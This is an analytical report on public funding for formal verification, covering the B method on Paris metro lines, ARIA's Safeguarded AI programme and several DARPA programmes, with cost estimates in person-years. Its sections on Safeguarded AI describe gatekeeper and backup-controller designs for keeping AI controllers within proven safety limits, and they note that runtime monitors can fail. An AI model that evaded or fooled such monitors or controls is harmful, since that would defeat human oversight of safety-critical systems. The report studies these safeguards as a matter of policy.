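RATP also spent "several millions €" on turning Alsthom's tool into Atelier B, according to Lecomte, who calls the initial funding a "one-man decision". Bonvoisin lists SNCF, INRETS, GEC Alsthom and the software company Steria as partners in the work. How much the partners contributed does not appear to be public, and neither does the share of the line 14 contract spent on verification.

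RATP later wrote formal methods into its calls for tender. A French legal framework from 2002 required an independent assessor for urban rail systems, but RATP also kept its own team to check suppliers' safety cases. Lecomte and colleagues, who work for the company that maintains Atelier B, would not expect many firms to adopt the method voluntarily. In their experience, industry uses formal methods if a standard or a customer demands them, or if they make some process ten times faster. They cite Météor as an example of a customer's demand.

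This route gave the engineers a real system to specify, an opening date to meet, and a customer, RATP, that knew enough about railways to notice when a specification was wrong. The suppliers could also sell the result elsewhere. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) reports that Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other metros. Alstom's comparable product runs on more than 100 lines and has about a quarter of the world market for radio-based train control. Both companies would have had less reason to invest in B if RATP had paid only for a research report.

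But RATP's use of B depended on what suppliers could deliver. In 2001, RATP began replacing its interlocking systems, which stop trains from taking conflicting routes, and tried modelling their principles in B. Bonvoisin reports that the language was too far from what signalling engineers knew, and that no supplier was building computerised interlockings with it. RATP instead chose a formal technique that checks a model's possible states automatically.

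### Did it cost no more than conventional development?

Companies that use B often say that it costs no more than conventional development. The claim is weakest for SACEM. Craigen and colleagues found that the participants believed the cost had not increased, but they had no figures to support this. GEC Alsthom also told Craigen and colleagues that formal methods had saved nothing on testing. The 120,000 hours must therefore have been an extra cost, unless satisfying RATP another way would have been equally expensive.

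The case is stronger for Line 14, because proof replaced some of the usual testing. Matra's process, as Boulanger and Gallardo describe it, had no unit or integration tests, which check the parts of a program separately and then in combination. It kept only functional tests of the finished software. It is impossible to tell whether the saving covered the cost of the proof without knowing how many hours unit and integration tests took on a comparable project. The saving almost certainly did not also cover RATP's spending on tools and its second validation.

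Didier Essamé and Daniel Dollé of Siemens, who worked on the control system for New York's Canarsie line, said that "building software using B is not more expensive than using conventional methods", as quoted in Leuschel's 2021 slides. They added that, because of their experience with the method, B is cheaper over the whole process from specification to validation. By then Siemens had the tools, trained staff and models from earlier lines. Lecomte reports that Siemens's refinement tool brought the cost of safety-critical software down to that of ordinary software. Both claims come from businesses that sell B or products made with it, and neither includes a cost breakdown.

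Using less specialised staff may also have helped. Lecomte and colleagues describe the usual team as software engineers with introductory training and one resident expert, often with a doctorate. Such a team is enough for a familiar product, but in a project with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, the same company needed its best people and up to 190 revisions of a model. The technique found no market.

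*Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a more recent and even more favourable estimate from 4SECURail, a European railway project, whose cost-benefit analysis put the benefits of formal methods at about five times the costs. This is a projection for adopting formal methods in railway signalling, so it doesn't show what Siemens or RATP spent.

The developers' claim is plausible for a supplier that already has the tools and is making another version of a product it knows well. Its competitors would have to meet the same safety standards by testing, which is also expensive. But the evidence contradicts the claim for the first system of its kind. SACEM's engineers spent more than half of their validation effort on proof and respecification, and RATP then had to pay for better tools before anyone could repeat the work at a reasonable cost.

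## How much is ARIA spending on Safeguarded AI, on what, and until when?

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI a headline budget of £59m and plans to finish the programme at the end of 2027. ARIA publishes a sum for each funding call, so the money is easier to trace than the Australian or French spending. It has chosen teams for calls worth £27.5m in total. It is offering another £20m for cybersecurity, but had not named any teams for that money by early December 2026. The published calls do not account for the remaining £11.5m.

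ARIA has cancelled £26.4m of planned work on AI systems that would come with mathematical guarantees, which reflects the programme's move from verifying AI to using AI for verification.

### The gatekeeper plan

David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote the original plan in early 2024. Dalrymple objected that existing safety tests only sample what a model does. Testers run a finite list of prompts, or skilled users try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and neither method reveals much about prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome that would hold under every plausible starting condition.

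The gatekeeper was supposed to provide this in three steps:

1. Experts and AI assistants write a world model, for example of a power grid, and a specification of what counts as harm. People review every change.
2. An AI searches for a certificate that the system in control of the grid meets the specification, and a small, formally verified program checks the certificate.
3. If the search fails, a training process adjusts the controller until its safety is easier to prove.

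One sample specification in the plan sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 and ignores harm that would have happened anyway:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 0.0001

Suppose a world model has 100,000 equally likely futures in which the AI runs the grid, and a power cut harms a hospital patient in 50 of them. In 45 of those 50, the same patient would have been harmed without the AI. Only the other five count against the AI, a rate of 1 in 20,000, so it passes. It would fail if 15 futures counted against it.

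Dalrymple also suggested a method for networks that nobody can certify in advance. Before each action, a fast checker verifies that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. Every action that passes leaves the backup able to recover, so the guarantee holds at every step, even if the main network is a black box.

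ARIA wanted to demonstrate all this in at least one area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing Britain's power grid was an obvious candidate, because it cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The most ambitious goal was to get governments and companies to agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple argued that they might agree if the approach could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

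### The original calls

Dalrymple divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications. The tools part covered the mathematical theory, the software infrastructure, the interfaces for human experts, and social questions such as who decides what risk is acceptable. The table shows what ARIA planned to spend before it changed the programme's direction.

| Part of the plan | Call | Sum | Teams |
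|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | April 2024 | £3.5m for the first year | 10–16 expected, 22 projects funded |
| Applications, first phase | August 2024 | £5.4m | about 10 expected |
| Social questions | October 2024 | £3.4m, plus £1m later | 2–6 expected, 6 funded |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 expected |
| Machine learning, proposals | April 2025 | £1m | up to 5 |
| Machine learning, main award | June 2025 | £18m | 1 |
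| Applications, second phase | planned for 2026 | £8.4m | 2–4 |

These sums come to £54.9m, which leaves £4.1m of the headline budget. Some of that was presumably for later years of theory work, since ARIA's announcement of the theory call covers only the first year. The sum for the second phase of applications is slightly uncertain, because ARIA gives it as £8.4m in the summary of its call and £8.2m further on.

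If ARIA divided the money equally, each of the 22 theory projects would get about £160,000 for the first year. Most of the researchers work at British universities, and many study category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Together they are to write a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will express world models, specifications and certificates.

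The infrastructure teams turn this definition into working software. ARIA wanted them to build a shared store for world models and specifications that tracks every change, and programs that check several kinds of proof. The interface teams design ways for experts who aren't mathematicians to write and review such models. ARIA gave the infrastructure teams 27 months and the interface teams 30, with a decision after the first year on whether each project should continue.

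ARIA began its work on applications with pilots, in which teams talked to potential users, collected data, and drafted models and specifications by hand for the later tools to work on. For example, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they described. The six teams on social questions study topics such as how to make AI follow the law and how to combine conflicting preferences about safety. Under the call for this work, their projects could run for up to 18 months from March 2025.

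### Why ARIA dropped the machine-learning award

The £18m for machine learning was the largest item, at 31% of the headline budget. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* described it as money to "kickstart" the research. It would have gone to one British non-profit. ARIA ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts because it expected the results to be open to misuse and did not think such hosts would have strong enough governance and security.

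The organisation would have had four technical objectives for its AI systems, which were to help write world models, reason reliably about them, verify that a plan was safe, and train controllers that performed well within proven safety limits. ARIA first paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. In June 2025, ARIA specified that applicants for the main award, whether or not they had received this money, had to submit 30 to 50 pages and show that outside funders would add at least £3.6m.

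ARIA then cancelled the award around the time of the deadline, 1 October 2025. Dalrymple explained the decision in a November interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had measured the same trend. Dalrymple now expected "many of these capabilities to come online soon by default" and thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once when this came up in a conversation with Dalrymple and Ammann.

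The reasoning is strong for the first three objectives, because any good general model is likely to improve at writing formal descriptions, reasoning about them and searching for proofs. It is weaker for training a provably safe controller, because a better general model does not contain such a controller. AI agents might become able to do that research too, but someone would still have to assign and fund it, and none of ARIA's later calls is devoted to it.

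The cancellation also left gaps in the plans for the programme's tools. Under the original timetable, the machine-learning organisation was due to approve the tools' requirements in May 2026 and start maintaining the code in autumn 2027. In the revised plan, Ammann lists how the tools will be maintained after the programme ends as an open question.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA next cancelled the second phase of applications, which would have turned the best pilots into products for areas such as power grids and supply chains. According to the programme's website, ARIA did this because it had designed the applications on the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, which it now regards as false. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems of people who choose to use one, so if attackers can get powerful AI as easily as anyone else, it makes sense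 to spend more on protecting their targets. The pilots already under way kept their funding to the end, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

Dalrymple gave two practical reasons for preferring computing. Information technology projects produce results faster than those involving physical infrastructure, which matters if AI is going to change society soon. People will also need better tools to oversee AI agents as the agents take on longer research tasks. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet.

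Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led HACMS, the American programme that put seL4 into autonomous vehicles. ARIA dropped the machine-learning award before Fisher took over.

Ammann's plan of May 2026 has only two parts, tools and applications. ARIA renumbered them, so "TA2" means machine learning in older documents and applications in newer ones. The plan confirms that the programme has run since mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027, which makes it about three and a half years long, slightly less than the four ARIA originally announced.

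### The cybersecurity call

On 20 May 2026, ARIA invited proposals for £20m of work on verified security software. Ammann plans to fund three to six "blue teams" with about £2.5m to £3.5m each. They will write software good enough for real use and prove its main security properties, using AI for much of the work. A separate "red team", with a budget of £2m to £3m, will try to break everything the blue teams produce.

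The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component while the red team watches. The red team then has one week to attack it. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and agrees with ARIA on its next target, and that target can be more ambitious if AI has improved in the meantime. There may be up to six blue teams, so the red team could have to attack six systems in the same week.

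One suggested target is a controller for networks that use WireGuard, a common program for encrypted connections. The controller would decide which devices can find and reach which others. A blue team would have to prove that every device receives only the connections the organisation's policy allows, and that this stays true whenever someone adds a device, replaces a key, changes the policy or withdraws access. For instance, if a company blocks a stolen laptop, no other machine may keep old settings that still let the laptop connect. The proof would assume that WireGuard itself and the service that establishes each user's identity work correctly.

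The budgets reflect how much Ammann expects of AI. A typical team would have two to four people but could spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles, that comes to as much as £1.4m, or 40% to 56% of a team's grant. Ammann contrasts this approach with the 27 person-years that seL4 took. That figure is close to the total in Klein and colleagues' list for the kernel, its first proof and the two main security proofs.

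It is not yet clear who will do the work. ARIA intended to choose the first teams by 31 July and start on 1 September 2026, but on 3 December it was still promising on the programme's website to announce them "in the coming months". Some may already have started without an announcement. A second round closed on 31 October and decisions were due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), a notice from a government-backed network. But ARIA's *Funding* page listed the call as open in late November. ARIA reserves the right to make no awards in a given round.

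Every project must finish by the end of November 2027, whenever it starts. A team that begins in January 2027 will have time for five full cycles, compared with seven or eight for one that began on schedule.

### An account of the £59m

The table shows ARIA's funding for Safeguarded AI as of early December 2026. The figures are the amounts in ARIA's calls, which do not show what ARIA agreed to pay each team or how much the teams have spent.

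| Use | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, first year | £3.5m | 22 projects funded |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2m | teams chosen |
| Social questions | £3.4m | six teams funded |
| Machine learning, proposals | £1.0m | finished |
| Applications, pilots | £5.4m | scheduled to end in March 2026 |
| **Teams chosen** | **£27.5m** | |
| Cybersecurity | £20.0m | open, no teams announced |
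| **Not explained by the calls** | **£11.5m** | |
| **Headline budget** | **£59.0m** | |

Ammann's plan gives some idea of where the £11.5m went. It says ARIA moved the £18m for machine learning into tools, which were fully funded by May 2026. But the programme's website lists no new call for tools, so ARIA probably gave the money to existing teams or made awards without an open competition.

The £18m for tools, the £20m for cybersecurity and the £27.5m for teams already chosen add up to £65.5m, which is £6.5m more than the headline budget. ARIA therefore cannot have spent the full £18m on tools if it also spends the full £20m on cybersecurity. Funding for later years of theory and the extra £1m for social questions would increase the excess. ARIA had planned a call for that £1m in late 2026, but the call has not yet appeared on its website.

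Part of the explanation may be that the £20m is a maximum. Three blue teams at the lowest price and one red team would cost £9.5m, bringing the total to £55m. Six blue teams at the highest price and one red team would cost £24m, which is more than the £20m available. If ARIA does spend the full £20m, at least £6.5m must come from money originally allocated to machine learning, unless some of the earlier awards were smaller than announced.

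### How much is for proofs about AI itself?

ARIA originally planned to spend £32.8m, or 56% of the headline budget, on machine learning and applications, which covered building AI systems with guarantees and putting them to use. It went ahead with only £6.4m of this, for the pilots and the machine-learning proposals, neither of which involved proving anything about a trained network.

ARIA now has up to £20m for using AI to verify other software. A little of this could indirectly benefit AI systems, because ARIA would also accept proposals to secure the software that AI models run on. Such a project might prove that one customer's data cannot leak to another, or that an intruder cannot tamper with a model's weights, the learned values that determine its behaviour.

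The £17.7m for theory, infrastructure and interfaces serves both purposes, and ARIA does not divide it between them. The titles of the 22 theory projects give a rough guide. Four name machine learning, neural networks or AI agents as the thing to be verified or made safe. If every theory project received an equal share, those four would together get about £0.6m in the first year. This underestimates spending on work relevant to AI, because other projects develop certificates that could also apply to neural networks. Ammann also wants the infrastructure to store and check such certificates. But no open call specifically funds work to prove that an AI system behaves safely.

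ARIA's own documents contain a good argument against the change. In August 2024, the agency excluded verified software from its call for applications, reasoning that AI researchers already considered such software possible and valuable, whereas ARIA exists to "change the perception of what's possible or valuable". Ammann answers that verification has been too slow and expensive for most software, and that AI could change this. Few people doubt that a team of experts can verify a kernel over many years, but verifying ordinary security software in weeks would be new.

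ARIA dropped the machine-learning award because it expected AI companies to develop the capability anyway, and they may also learn to verify software without public money. Dalrymple argues that an open set of tools would speed this up. Companies want difficult tasks to train their models on, and a proof checker gives feedback that a model cannot easily cheat, because a proof has to cover every case. This is plausible, but it suggests ARIA's money will matter most for work that companies have less reason to do, such as writing good specifications for public infrastructure and helping the operators who have to adopt the results.

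Ammann estimates that 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. On that estimate, even perfectly verified software would leave more than half of the cost untouched. But Ammann puts the 30–40% at more than a trillion pounds a year, so a small reduction would easily repay the £20m.

The larger loss is to the programme's original aim. A verified firewall can keep intruders out of a power grid, but it cannot stop an AI system that the operator has put in charge of the grid from making a dangerous decision. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and has raised the possibility of another funding call in 2027. Any team funded through that call would have less than a year before the programme ends.

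## What other public money goes to verifying AI?

Apart from ARIA, the largest public funder of AI verification seems to be the American defence research agency DARPA. Its budget documents and contract announcements add up to about $117m since 2018. Of this, $111m is for programmes on AI systems themselves and $6m is for tools to verify ordinary software. The real total must be higher, because DARPA does not seem to have announced overall budgets for three of the five programmes involved.

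The table groups programmes by what they are meant to verify or study. Only the first two groups count as verification funding. Years given for American sums are fiscal years, which run from October to September.

| Programme | Sum | Dates | What the work should establish | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI systems themselves** | | | | |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | $58.8m for 2018–20, later years unclear | from 2017 | Vehicles and aircraft stay safe while they learn | Ended |
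| ANSR (DARPA) | $46.6m for 2023–26 | from 2022 | Systems that combine neural networks and rules behave as intended | Ended or nearly so |
| AIQ (DARPA) | No total announced, $5.5m in two contracts | 2025–28 | What a generative model can and cannot do | Running |
| CLARA (DARPA) | No total announced, up to $2m per award | 2026–28 | Learning and reasoning can be combined with high assurance | Starting |
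| Verifiability group, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (UKRI) | About £3m | 2020–24 | Autonomous systems meet their specifications | Ended |
| **Ordinary software verified with AI's help** | | | | |
| PROVERS (DARPA) | No total announced, $6m in one contract | from 2023 | Defence software is free of certain defects | Probably running |
| **AI safety research in general (not counted)** | | | | |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $10.9m awarded, partly private | from 2023 | Various | Closed to applicants |
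| AI Forge (DARPA, NSF and others) | About $0.75m–$3m per project | from 2026 | Various | Starting |
| Alignment Project (AI Security Institute) | £15m at launch, partly private | from 2025 | Various | Running |
| **Mathematics (not counted)** | | | | |
| expMath (DARPA) | No total announced, $7.6m in two awards | 2026–28 | New theorems | Running |

### Assured Autonomy and machines that keep learning

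DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, a programme for machines such as driverless cars and drones. DARPA explains on the programme's page that established ways of assuring safety assume a machine stops learning once it enters service. If it keeps learning, a proof from the design stage may no longer apply.

DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a synopsis from the Pentagon's testing office, gives the goal of DARPA's programme as "continual assurance". Engineers make a provisional case for a machine's safety when they design it, then keep checking and updating that case while the machine operates.

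Suppose a delivery drone flies at 10 metres a second and needs 20 metres to stop. Engineers can prove that it will not hit a stationary obstacle, provided its neural network detects every obstacle at least 20 metres away. They cannot prove that the network always will, so a monitor on board estimates how far away the network can reliably detect obstacles. If fog cuts this distance to 15 metres, the guarantee no longer holds. The drone can restore it by slowing to 8 metres a second, where it needs about 13 metres to stop. The weak point is the monitor, because its estimate is a measurement and can be wrong.

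Assured Autonomy's budget was $15.7m in 2018 and $17.5m in 2019, and DARPA requested $25.6m for 2020, according to *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), part of the agency's annual budget request. DARPA's budget for AI and human-machine cooperation more than doubled over the same period, so the programme's share of it fell from 23% to 16%. The programme also covered simulation-based testing, system design and safer methods of machine learning, and DARPA did not say how much of the money was for formal verification.

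The first phase lasted 18 months. Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program*. They tested an experimental system in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. The researchers specified exactly what counted as staying on course, which allowed a program to search simulated conditions for failures. It found cases in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. Retraining the network removed several of these failures. This work left the network better tested but did not prove that it was safe in the remaining conditions.

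DARPA conceded in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report on the first phase of Assured Autonomy, that formal safety assurances still lagged behind the technology. It attributed the lag to the systems' reliance on machine learning. The Pentagon's testing office still listed Assured Autonomy in May 2022, but the programme appears to have ended soon afterwards.

### ANSR and CLARA: adding rules to the network

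DARPA opened its next programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), to proposals in June 2022. Assured Autonomy had mostly tried to put checks around a network. For ANSR, DARPA asked for new kinds of AI that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules. People can read and check a rule, unlike a network's learned values.

For example, a hospital might use a network to predict how well each drug would work for a patient, and a rule to exclude any drug listed as dangerous in combination with one the patient already takes. Engineers could then prove that the system never recommends a listed combination, whatever the network predicts. They would not have proved that the predictions are right or that the list is complete.

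CSIAC, a defence information service, quotes ANSR's programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, describing trust as confidence in a system's ability to "perform an underspecified task". This is an awkward goal for formal verification, which needs an exact specification. The rules can specify part of the system exactly, but the rest of the task remains underspecified.

ANSR's budget rose from $9.6m in 2023 to $14m in 2024 and $19m in 2025, but DARPA requested $4m for 2026. The figures are from DARPA's budget book, as cited in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). In July 2025 its analyst attributed the drop partly to a budget reorganisation and thought the programme was probably close to completion. The 2026 budget year ended in September, so ANSR either has finished or is spending money from earlier budgets.

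CLARA takes up a similar idea with smaller awards. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) describes it as exploratory research into new foundations for combining learning and reasoning with high assurance. In its answers to applicants, DARPA (2026) limits each award to $2m over two years, including any money the team contributes. This covers a feasibility study and an optional proof-of-concept phase. *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) lists possible applications including military planning, supply chains and treatment decisions for patients with several conditions. Proposals were due on 17 April 2026, so the teams have had little time to produce anything.

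### AIQ: guarantees for language models

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) is the American programme most directly concerned with the kind of AI people now use every day. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), states that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist". AIQ is meant to develop such methods for generative models.

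Like Dalrymple, DARPA objects that tests only sample what a model does. On its *AIQ* programme page, it adds that there is no reason to expect a model to give the same answers even after a simple rewording of the questions. The agency wants mathematics that extends test results to untested questions.

One of the tools DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Let f(x) be the probability that a model answers question x correctly, and let d(x, y) be some measure of how different two questions are. The condition is that, for a fixed number L and every pair of questions,

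|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and a reworded version is at a distance of 0.1. If L is 0.5, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.05, so the model must answer the reworded version correctly at least 85% of the time, and nobody has to test it. If L is 20, the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing because probabilities only run from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore need a measure of distance that makes sense for language, and a proof that L is small for a real model.

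Poor scoring can also make a model look less predictable than it is. DARPA cites research on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. For example, a series of models might improve steadily, getting each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. If the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the score goes from 3% to 77%, with most of the rise at the end.

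DARPA divided the work between theory teams and testing teams, and no organisation can do both. The theorists work at up to three levels:

- Specific problems. Given a model's results on some questions, they predict its results on others that the testers have held back. The prediction should be within 5% of the actual value, so if the model gets 80% right, it must lie between 76% and 84%.
- Classes of problems. They predict performance across a whole type of task, including tasks that combine several skills.
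- Natural classes. Given a type of task, they work out which model suits it best, for instance whether Llama or Phi-2, two freely available models, would be better at logical reasoning.

Meeting the 5% target alone would not provide a guarantee. A theory might predict accurately on every test set without being proven, and a proven lower limit might be too low to come within 5%. AIQ needs results that are both rigorous and accurate. Even those results would mostly concern how often a model succeeds. A hospital might learn that a model gives correct advice at least 97% of the time, but not whether its wrong advice is harmless. The drone's engineers, by contrast, could at least state the event they wanted to rule out.

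DARPA planned two 18-month phases, starting in January 2025. The research institute SRI International received its contract in May, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a reprint of the government's award notice. The first phase therefore probably ended between July and November 2026, and the second should last into 2028.

SRI's contract is worth $1.77m. The software company Kitware has another for $3.7m to build the main testing system, MAGNET, which it describes in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Kitware mentions many other teams, so these two contracts are probably a small part of the total.

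The programme's early output is modest. Kitware's researchers presented a design for "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about an AI system and under what constraints, so that evaluators know what they are testing. The cards are a step towards a specification. AIQ also paid for part of the research in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), which found that shared circuits help predict whether a model's arithmetic carries over from one format to another. A circuit is a part of a network that does a particular job. DARPA asked for this kind of prediction, and looking inside the model may be a better basis for it than test scores alone. However, the result is a regularity observed in artificial data, not a mathematical guarantee.

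### PROVERS: tools for ordinary software

DARPA launched PROVERS in March 2023 to let software engineers use formal methods without special training (DARPA, 2023). The tools are meant to guide engineers towards designs that are easy to prove correct and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when the software changes. Repair can take a lot of effort, as the seL4 team found when it changed its specification.

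PROVERS belongs in the table because it builds on an earlier DARPA effort to apply machine learning to proof repair, which the agency mentions in *PROVERS*. But its published aims are mostly about helping people, and it is unclear how much of the money goes to AI. The only contract with a known value, which BAE Systems (2024) announced in December 2024, provides $6m for a framework to help developers write secure defence software.

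DARPA (2024) put the Pentagon's direct spending on cybersecurity at $6.6bn a year in a presentation to possible applicants. A tool that cut this by 0.1% would pay for BAE's contract within a year. The same presentation lists eight programmes on secure software, including PROVERS and HACMS. Most have no stated connection with AI, so they are not in the table.

A newer programme could provide better evidence on whether such tools work. GrantExec's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes the 18-month plan, which starts in December 2025. A red team first attacks a piece of real defence software. Defence contractors and tool developers then apply formal methods to it, and a red team attacks the result. Comparing the two attacks is more informative than the absence of known bugs in a finished system, but it does not isolate the effect of the proofs. The developers will know what the first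 attack found, and fixing those faults would improve the software even without formal methods. DARPA's description does not mention AI, so this programme is also outside the count.

### Why expMath does not count

The Exponentiating Mathematics programme (expMath) funds AI that proves theorems, with the aim of speeding up research in pure mathematics. When applicants asked whether uses such as software verification would count in judging proposals or evaluating the techniques, DARPA (2025) said no.

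The programme runs for three years from January 2026, with a progress evaluation every six months, according to HigherGov (2025), a site that lists public contracts. NYU is one of 13 teams in the first group. Another, at the University of California, Los Angeles, has $5m and includes the mathematician Terence Tao, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). A third, from Maryland and MIT, has $2.6m, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*.

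If these two awards are typical, the 13 teams will receive about $49m in total, slightly more than ANSR's total over four years. Some of what they build will probably help with software too, since a system that finds formal proofs in mathematics can also attempt proof obligations. But unlike a mathematician, who starts from a statement to prove, someone verifying software has to write the statement first, and expMath does not pay for that work.

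### General safety research

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of American university research, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 (NSF, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). NSF later presented its awards as part of a commitment to studying "how we can guarantee the safety of AI systems", but the programme covers much more than guarantees. A forum post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, more accurately describes the subject as empirical AI safety. The topics it lists include transparency and anomaly detection, on which projects may be useful without proving anything.

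The forum post gives the size of the call as $20m, while Cooper (2024) reports that 11 projects shared $10.9m, or about $1m each. The call had two deadlines, so the $10.9m may cover only some of the awards. Not all of the money is public, because Open Philanthropy, a private funder, recommended a $5m grant to NSF for the programme. That is a quarter of the larger figure and almost half of the smaller one. NSF has since archived the call and does not appear to have renewed it.

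DARPA, NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are now working together on AI Forge. NSF describes the goal as AI that is more reliable, easier for its operators to understand, and secure against attack. University teams will do the research in one-year projects. Each may receive between $750,000 and $3m, according to Granted AI, a grant-advice site. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), sets out national security challenges, and proofs could help with some of them. A year is very little time for that kind of work, given that the first seL4 proof took more than four years.

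### Other countries

Britain has funded two relevant schemes besides Safeguarded AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, started a £33m programme on trustworthy autonomous systems in 2020. About £3m of this funded a group working on verifiability until 2024. In July 2025, the government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15m from public and private sources. It covers many approaches to making AI act as people intend, so it counts as general safety research.

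Germany's Cyberagentur, a federal agency for security research, has a programme on provable cybersecurity. The programme covers trustworthy hardware and software in general, so any benefit to AI would be indirect. In the European Union and Asia, most of the work seems to happen in individual projects within general research schemes. For instance, Japan's ERATO scheme supported a long project on mathematical methods for systems such as self-driving cars. The total funding for such projects is hard to calculate because funders rarely report verification separately.

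### What the $117m leaves out

The American total consists of $58.8m for Assured Autonomy, $46.6m for ANSR, $5.5m for AIQ and $6m for PROVERS. It understates the programmes' cost because it omits Assured Autonomy's budget after 2020, all of CLARA, and every AIQ and PROVERS contract except the three whose values are known. DARPA can also fund similar work outside its named programmes. In a general call for 2026, for example, it invited ideas for AI systems that are more energy-efficient and "assured".

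The total probably overstates spending on proofs. Assured Autonomy also funded testing and machine learning, and ANSR also funded building new kinds of AI. The figures for Assured Autonomy in 2020 and ANSR in 2026 are requests, so the amounts spent may differ.

On either measure, this is a small activity for the agency. DARPA requested $5.04bn for 2027, and ANSR's largest annual budget, $19m, is less than 0.4% of that. Both of the larger programmes on AI systems have ended or nearly ended. None of the American programmes seems to have had a cancellation like that of ARIA's machine-learning award. But DARPA has replaced ANSR's budget with awards of at most $2m under CLARA and an undisclosed sum for AIQ, which is now the main test of whether anyone can prove something useful about a large language model.

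## How do the old and new efforts compare in person-years, and how far would the money stretch?

ARIA's £59m would pay for roughly 240 to 390 person-years of work, at a full cost of £150,000 to £250,000 each. That is 9 to 16 times the 25 person-years that seL4 took, and more than the 197 that went into SACEM. How much software the money could verify depends on how quickly proof effort grows with program size. If effort is proportional to size, it would cover a few hundred thousand lines of software like seL4. If effort grows with the square of the size, as research on the seL4 proofs suggests it might, the limit is closer to 60,000 lines.

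### What does a person-year cost?

Nobody seems to have published a British rate for proof engineers, so the range is based on older projects. The two commonly used prices per line for seL4 imply $139,000 and $244,000 per person-year. If prices have risen by 40% to 50% since then and a pound is worth $1.30, these come to about £150,000 and £280,000 today. Slides by Woodcock (2019) put the safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station at 100 person-years and about £10m, or £100,000 per person-year. The station opened in 1995 and prices have roughly doubled since, so that is about £200,000 today.

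ARIA's planned cybersecurity teams would cost at least slightly more than £250,000 per person-year. A team with the smallest grant, £2.5m, could spend £1.4m on computing over seven eight-week cycles. Four people would work 4.3 person-years in that time, so the remaining £1.1m would come to £255,000 per person-year. Two people with the largest grant would cost almost £1m per person-year. These costs must include much besides salaries and ordinary overheads, but they suggest that £250,000 per person-year is not too high.

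At the same rates, the £27.5m for teams ARIA has already chosen would buy 110 to 183 person-years. DARPA's $117m would buy 360 to 600, half of them in its Assured Autonomy program. DARPA doesn't publish how much of that work was formal verification, so its total is hard to rank against the others.

SACEM's makers reported their effort in hours, so converting it to person-years doesn't require a labour cost. At 1,600 hours a year, their 315,000 hours are about 197 person-years, and the 120,000 hours of formal methods are 75. At 1,800 hours a year, the figures would be 175 and 67.

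### How the ranking changes

All figures in the table are person-years.

| Basis of the count | seL4 | SACEM | Line 14 | Safeguarded AI | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole effort, with ARIA's headline budget | 25 | 197 | unknown | 236–393 | Safeguarded AI |
| Whole effort, with ARIA's chosen teams only | 25 | 197 | unknown | 110–183 | SACEM |
| Formal work, including tools | 20.5 | 75 | unknown | 71–118 | SACEM or Safeguarded AI |
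| Formal work on products, without general tools | 11.5 | 75 | unknown | 6–26 | SACEM |
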